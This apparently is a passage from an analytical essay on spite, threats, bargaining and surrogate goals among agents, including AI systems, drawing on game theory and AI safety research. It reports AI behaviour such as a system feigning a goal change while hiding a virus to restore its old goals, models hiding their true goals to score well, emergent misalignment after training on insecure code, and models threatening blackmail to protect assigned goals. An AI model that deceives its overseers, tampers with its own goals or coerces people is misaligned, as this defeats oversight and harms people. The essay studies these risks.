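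Treutlein proves that beliefs about correlation between agents' choices can support any outcome that improves on the one they would reach if each simply pursued its own aims, provided nobody is worse off. For any such outcome, there are beliefs about how the choices are correlated under which each agent does best by playing its part. The right beliefs can therefore sustain a deal that no court could enforce. But the result applies only to such improvements, and none are possible for two agents with exactly opposed preferences.

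The one exception works like the bets between opposed agents. Suppose an agent like A or an agent like B controls each of many distant places. Under a proposed compromise, every agent would give up one unit in its own place to benefit the other kind. A thinks its own kind controls 40% of the places, while B thinks A's kind controls 60%. A and B therefore each expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per place. If they agreed on the proportions, at least one of them would have nothing to gain.

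But the disagreement is more likely to go the other way. In Treutlein's model, agents revise their beliefs about how common each kind is after learning which kind they are. If A and B each take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common, each expects the compromise to favour the other side.

### Disliking what exists elsewhere

An agent can sometimes trade for the removal of something it dislikes but will never see. Oesterheld imagines a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left, and another, far away, who cares about art and lives in a fascinating world full of wars and other crises. The art lover could relieve much of the suffering in her world with little loss to her art, and in return the other person could use his spare resources to create the kind of society she values. Each would be removing or creating something that matters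 more to the other.

A hateful agent could have its victims harmed through a deal with someone else. Suppose A hates a people who live far beyond its reach, beside D, who is indifferent to them. D could harm them to please A if D expected agents like A to serve D's wishes in return. The victims would have no part in the deal and probably wouldn't know why D had attacked them. If A instead hated D and wanted it gone, D would have nothing to gain from such a deal.

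This kind of trade is difficult because D has to guess what A wants. In a later post in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong notes that distant agents know nothing about any particular individual, so an agent with unusual wishes can't expect much from them. Hatred of one particular people is hard to guess from another part of the universe, but a dislike of suffering is easier because many kinds of creature might share it. Such trade therefore probably favours general aims over private feuds.

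Armstrong adds that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of cooperation between distant agents lists work on the subject up to 2025, but says the topic is not currently a research priority for the organization.

### Should cruel wishes count?

Agents that work out a compromise have to decide whose preferences it should serve. Oesterheld argues that they should count every preference that guides another cooperator's actions, because each would want the others to count all of its own. They can safely leave out agents that don't cooperate. But he thinks any stricter exclusion is risky, because an agent that looks for reasons to exclude others should expect them to do the same to it. On this view, it is hard to exclude the sadistic preferences of an agent that cooperates.

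Harsanyi reaches a different answer in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which asks what morality requires rather than what would serve the agents' own aims. As a utilitarian, he defines the good of society by adding up people's preferences, after correcting them for ignorance and poor reasoning. But he excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive the correction. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi still counts the malicious person as a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality."

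The philosopher J. J. C. Smart takes the opposite view in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagines a universe whose only conscious being wrongly believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and is delighted by the thought. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one in which the same being grieves over the imagined pain, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

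Smart admits that the case is repugnant but thinks people feel this way because real sadists do harm. He writes that children who got an electric shock every time they tasted cheese would come to find cheese itself disgusting. In his view, pleasures are bad only when they hurt somebody, and the harm real sadists do is enough to condemn them without discounting their pleasure.

This explains the repugnance well, but Smart's confidence about real cases depends on how many sadists there are. If a sadist's pleasure counts at all, enough sadists could in principle outweigh one victim's pain. Harsanyi's rule prevents this, but it is harder to defend within a theory that otherwise adds up satisfactions regardless of their source. In *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Riley (2008) says utilitarians can't consistently exclude some satisfactions while treating all satisfaction as the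 same in kind. He also reports the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that prejudice can be impossible to separate from a person's other wishes, as when someone wants to live in a neighbourhood because of who is kept out of it. Harsanyi accepted that the two might be inseparable, but thought a utilitarian could still refuse to count some choices because of their content.

Someone who follows Harsanyi's rule can also end up recommending something that everyone affected would reject. If A and B both have a spite weight of 2, neither will dig the ditch for an equal share of the harvest. A follower of Harsanyi would ignore the spite, count only the grain and advise them to dig, which may be good advice, though A and B have no reason of their own to take it.

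A sadist with other interests might still accept a compromise that ignored his sadism. If he also loved music, he could join a compromise that gave him music, as long as it was worth more to him than whatever he had to give up. A pure sadist would get nothing from such a compromise, so he would have no reason to join.

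## Threats, feigned hatred and mistaken hostility

An agent that only wants payment can look spiteful while making its demand. Suppose A tells B to hand over four sacks of grain or lose its barn, which holds ten sacks. Burning the barn would bring A no grain and would take effort that is as bad for A as losing one sack. The table gives A's utility if it wants only grain, and if it also has a spite weight of one half.

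| What happens | A wants only grain | A has a spite weight of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| B pays four sacks | 4 | 6 |
| A leaves B alone, unpaid | 0 | 0 |
| A burns the barn | −1 | 4 |

If A wants only grain, it would rather walk away than burn the barn, so B has no reason to believe the threat unless A binds itself. A might swear an oath in front of the village and spend half a sack on ale for the witnesses. If B then pays, A is 3½ sacks better off and can repeat the threat next month, as can any neighbour who hears about it. If everyone knows that B never pays, the oath only loses A the half sack. But A has to know this before it swears, because afterwards it will burn the barn if B refuses.

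If A is spiteful, A would burn the barn even if B couldn't pay. A policy of refusal doesn't change that motive, and A will burn the barn again when B rebuilds it, so B does better to pay. By the earlier formula, any payment above 2⅔ sacks is enough, so B can reject the demand for four and offer three, unless A has also sworn an oath.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, note that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 does not. It helps to ask what the agent would do if it knew the other side would never pay. The barista would still keep the coffee, but A, if it wanted only grain, would leave the barn alone.

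### When hatred pays

The more spiteful A is, the larger the share of the harvest from the ditch it can hold out for, so A has a reason to exaggerate its spite. A's minimum share is s/(1 + s), where s is its spite weight. If A's weight is 0.5 but it can make B believe it is 2, A can demand 6⅔ of the ten sacks instead of 3⅓.

A can also lose the deal by feigning too much spite. If B has a spite weight of 0.5, it will not let A have more than two thirds of the harvest. If A claims a weight of 3, it demands three quarters, so they don't dig the ditch.

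Miller and colleagues describe a similar danger with two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. A stubborn agent, one that would be desperately unhappy with less than $80, will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two stubborn agents get nothing from each other. Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally when they meet and accept $20 from a stubborn one. If few agents are stubborn, the stubborn ones average almost $80 a meeting and the ordinary ones about $50. The advantage disappears when 60% of agents are stubborn. Both kinds then average $32, compared with the $50 everyone would get if nobody were stubborn.

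AI systems could run into the same problem if they can bind themselves quickly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

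### Telling a pose from real spite

B can test A's hatred by offering a choice between two deals. In one, A gains five sacks and B gains three. In the other, A gains three and B gains one. If A's true spite weight is 2, A values these deals at −1 and 1 and takes the smaller one. If the weight is only 0.5, A values them at 3.5 and 2.5, so it has to take the deal it likes less to pretend that its weight is 2. A may well do this if fooling B will gain it an extra 3⅓ sacks from the next ditch. The test is more reliable when the deals are large compared with what A could gain later by fooling B.

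A's behaviour when it thinks nobody is watching is better evidence. Someone feigning hatred has no reason to harm B in secret, since the harm is only useful if B or others learn who did it. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, by contrast, people destroyed more when the damage could have been blamed on chance.

An AI system might not have to feign hatred, because it could change its own goals. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's suggestion that a system might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to an opponent to deter an attack. They argue that a system would change its goals in this way if it expected that to serve its old goals, cared how others treated it, and could let others see at least part of its new goals. A system far more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason to change its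 goals.

The same method could make a system more trustworthy. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximizer that fears being switched off gives its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips, because the programmers would not believe a promise to look after them.

Once a system has made itself vengeful, its hatred is real and B's tests will detect it. The system would carry out revenge that its earlier self would have thought wasteful, and it would generally not want to change back. But the earlier self would have done better still by only appearing to change. Miller and colleagues suggest it might hide a virus near its code that would later restore its old goals. Other systems would expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, for example by having a program they all trust inspect the code and reveal only the goals.

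### How an AI system could become spiteful

Few people would set out to build a spiteful AI system. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton describe four ways training might produce one anyway.

Spite might emerge as a commitment device. If agents in training can tell what their opponents want, those that enjoy retaliating will win more concessions, and training will favour them without any agent having to plan it. This is most likely in games like Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather swerve if the other won't. In the evolutionary models that the post cites, selection doesn't favour such preferences when others can't observe them.

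Spite might also raise an agent's score directly. Suppose a developer trains n agents together and scores each by its own points minus the average of the others' points. Each point a rival loses then raises an agent's score by 1/(n − 1), which has the same effect as a spite weight of that size towards each rival. With two agents the weight is 1, which makes their interests exactly opposed. With five agents it is 0.25, and with 101 it is 0.01.

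In 1970, the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that natural selection can favour behaviour that harms both an animal and its victims if the victims are less likely than average to share the animal's genes. Most of an animal's neighbours meet this condition in a small, closed population, but the effect fades as the population grows. In a 2014 model of the ultimatum game by the philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead, agents mostly met others unlike themselves. This made fair offers more likely to evolve, but spite evolved too.

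In 2023, a reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* objected that the comparison with evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language model training did not then include. The objection doesn't apply to the other two routes.

A system may learn to value retaliation by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. It may also get there through faulty generalization, by learning something useful in training and applying it too broadly. Human vengeance may be an example of such generalization. It probably evolved to deter attacks, but a review quoted in the post reports that people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, and that they base the punishment more on the offence than on how the punishment will affect future behaviour.

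Training might fail to correct harsh punishments. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never reveals that it is excessive.

Some experiments have produced malice by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. According to the summary on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, said that AI should enslave humans, and gave misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. Training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture led to misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that narrow training can make models mirror human antisocial behaviour.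 These results make the fourth route more plausible, although giving malicious advice does not show that a model would sacrifice anything to hurt someone.

### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues base their remedies on the four routes. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, reward them for helping others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove vindictive examples from the training data and tell the people who give demonstrations not to retaliate pointlessly. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict, then penalize spiteful responses to them.

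The penalties are hard to get right, because developers may want a system to punish bad behaviour to deter it. A crude penalty might also stop that kind of punishment and produce a system that anyone could exploit.

An opponent might also offer a less spiteful system worse terms. In the linear model, cutting a system's spite weight from 0.5 to 0 lowers the smallest share it will accept from one third to zero. If the system is bargaining on behalf of people, they bear the loss. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because opponents may not know how the system was trained or may have already settled on their demands. They also think reducing spite matters most if the system ends up with goals people didn't intend, in which case worse terms for the system are not necessarily worse for people.

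But in that case it is unclear whether developers could still influence its spite. If early habits in training shape the final goals, developers need to predict which habits will form and which goals they will produce. If early habits don't matter, a system might hide its real goals and do whatever earns a high score, and removing a few zero-sum games wouldn't change those goals. Macé and colleagues consider their proposals only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative", which seems fair given how little anyone knows about how habits form or how they shape goals.

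### Tests on language models

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to choose how to allocate points to themselves and another model. Each model chose once, again after being told it was ahead or behind, and a third time after being told what the other model had supposedly picked. The 56 pairings and 16 combinations of these messages made 896 conversations for each set of options. The table shows one set, with the spite weights at which a linear agent would choose each option.

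| Points for the model | Points for the other model | Spite weight that favours this option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Below 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| −1 | −6 | Above 0.75 |

Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that took many points from the other model, even when it lost points itself. It was probably choosing one of the last two options, which implies a weight of at least two thirds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option and gave ethical reasons for it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call these two models ethically rigid, but a model that chooses this option gives up one point to take six from the other model. A model that only wanted to avoid finishing behind would make the same choice.

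The experiment can't show that any of the models was spiteful. The points couldn't be exchanged for anything, the instructions described a 100-point evaluation, and the models were repeatedly told who was winning, so they may have been responding to an apparent instruction to compete. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also say that a model widens its lead in this set of options by scoring more, when it actually does so by scoring less. In another part of the study, the models rated their own envy between 4.73 and 6.73 on a seven-point scale, but a model can write an envious answer without tending to act enviously.

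Other results point away from spite. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with people in the ultimatum game. All except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. Someone who rejects $20 out of $100 gives up $20 to take $80 from the proposer, which spite alone could explain only if they put a weight of at least 0.25 on the proposer's loss. The other three families were less willing than people to give up money to make the proposer lose more, whether out of spite or a sense of fairness.

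Researchers could also use social value orientation, a standard psychological measure. The subject makes six choices about how to divide money with someone else, and the average amounts determine an angle:

arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), a Social Value Orientation angle below −12.04° counts as competitive. Someone who on average kept 80 and left 40 for the other person would score about −18°. But people who merely want to be ahead would get a similar score.

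Models' behavior in a game may also differ from their answers to a questionnaire. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to estimate how much they cared about their own and a partner's payoffs. In the final round of every game, all the models earned more for themselves than these estimates predicted.

Several tests measure harm done as a means to another goal. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), models could pay to punish uncooperative players. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents models with harmful actions of varying severity, such as threatening to reveal someone's affair unless the person complies with a demand. A model that makes this threat to protect its goal may have no wish to embarrass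 anyone.

None of these experiments isolates spite in a language model. A better test would let a model choose once, in private and with no mention of winning, whether to give up one of its own points to destroy one point belonging to an equal who had done nothing wrong. Since both would lose one point, a model that only wanted to be ahead would gain nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists spite among the tendencies worth measuring and sets a stricter standard, under which a model has a preference only if it acts on that preference across a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training.

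### When the opposition is a mistake

People also see hostility that isn't there. Negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. Macé and colleagues cite Andrea Caputo's 2013 review of negotiation research on this error, and Daniel Meegan's 2010 paper on a more general zero-sum bias, which its title describes as "perceived competition despite unlimited resources." Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems could learn the fixed-pie error from human negotiators.

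In the earlier example of two disputed fields, A cared more about the north and B about the south. If each assumes the other shares its tastes, A won't suggest taking the north and leaving B the south, because it thinks B would get the worse field. They may end up tossing a coin for both fields, which is worse for each of them than that split.

B could correct the mistake by saying that it prefers the south, but A might then pretend to want the south as well and demand something for giving it up. B can reveal less by offering A a choice between two things that B values equally, such as the northern field and one sack of grain. If their preferences were exactly opposed, A would be indifferent too. If A clearly prefers the field, their preferences are not exactly opposed. A could feign indifference, but it would then risk getting the grain instead of the field.

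The test doesn't show that A and B can make a deal. If A wants B dead, it might prefer the field to the sack and still prefer an attack to either.

B can also overestimate A's spite. Suppose both have a weight of 0.5, but B thinks A's is 2. B concludes that no division of the harvest would be acceptable to both, so it never proposes the ditch, although any split that gave each more than a third would satisfy them. B could test this belief by offering an even split, and would lose almost nothing if A refused. Such offers are more dangerous if B thinks A wants to kill it, since A might use what it receives in an attack. B could start with something that has no military use and offer more if A keeps its word.

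### Giving threats a harmless target

When a threat is real, B may still be able to change its target. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent add a meaningless goal to its existing ones, as a "honeypot" for threats.

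Suppose B puts up a scarecrow and commits itself to responding to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against the barn. Burning the scarecrow takes A effort worth 0.9 sacks, compared with 1 for the barn. A wants only grain and again demands four sacks. B gives in 70% of the time, and otherwise A carries out the threat.

| A's threat | A's average gain | B's average loss, by its original goals |
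|---|---|---|
| Burn the barn | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |
| Burn the scarecrow | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.53 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |

A is slightly better off threatening the scarecrow instead of the barn, and B is much better off if A does. The scarecrow protects B from losing the barn when negotiations fail, but not from extortion, because B pays as often as before.

B will be tempted to refuse more often now that only the scarecrow is at stake. If it gives in to only 20% of threats against the scarecrow, A's average gain from them falls to 0.08, and A goes back to threatening the barn. B therefore needs to convince A that it will respond to both threats in the same way. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other, which makes it hard to choose a suitable decoy.

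The scarecrow is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*). DiGiovanni defines this as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be.

Another version keeps the demands the same but changes what happens when they conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. They can agree in advance that, if both insist on their demands, they will fight for control without the device. They could go further and agree to accept the result of a simulated war.

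Both sides gain from such an agreement, but each may hesitate to make it. The other side may demand more if failure is less dangerous, willingness to sign might make an agent a more attractive target, and the two sides might insist on different improvements. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a result that partly answers these worries in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If agents are transparent enough to each other, they can use strategies that guarantee each an outcome at least as good for it as the trade it likes least, and each plausibly has its own reasons to use them. The result relies on assumptions about what agents believe and can verify, which DiGiovanni plans to examine further.

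The Center on Long-Term Risk's current agenda mainly aims to keep such agreements possible. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid a system from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda includes tests to identify models that make rash commitments of this kind, research on when agents would accept safe Pareto improvements, and preparations for handing some of that research to AI systems. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

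### When the agent wants the harm itself

A safe Pareto improvement has to be an improvement by A's own standards, and a spiteful A may not value a change that spares both sides harm. Suppose A would lose ten sacks of grain in a real war and B would lose twenty, while a simulated war would produce the same winner without the damage. If s is the weight A's spite gives to B's losses, switching to the simulation is worth 10 − 20s to A, so A prefers the real war when s is above one half. B could also offer A some grain, but the agreement would then change who gets what, as an ordinary bargain does.

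Surrogate goals have a better chance of working, but this depends on what A resents. Suppose A has a spite weight of one half, so that burning the barn is worth 4 to it. If A resents B having grain, burning the scarecrow gives it no pleasure, and it burns the barn. But suppose A wants to frustrate B's preferences, whatever they are, and B has changed itself so that it truly minds losing the scarecrow as much as the barn. Burning the scarecrow is then worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 to A, slightly more than burning the barn.

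Miller and colleagues describe a version of this trick in which a paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents. It modifies itself to hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of increasing the number of paperclips.

The decoy works only if A can't easily do both kinds of harm. If A has time to burn both the barn and the scarecrow, A gains 8.1, and B has only given A another way to hurt it. A may also care about what B wanted before B changed itself, in which case burning the scarecrow gains A nothing. The decoy also fails if A wants B dead.
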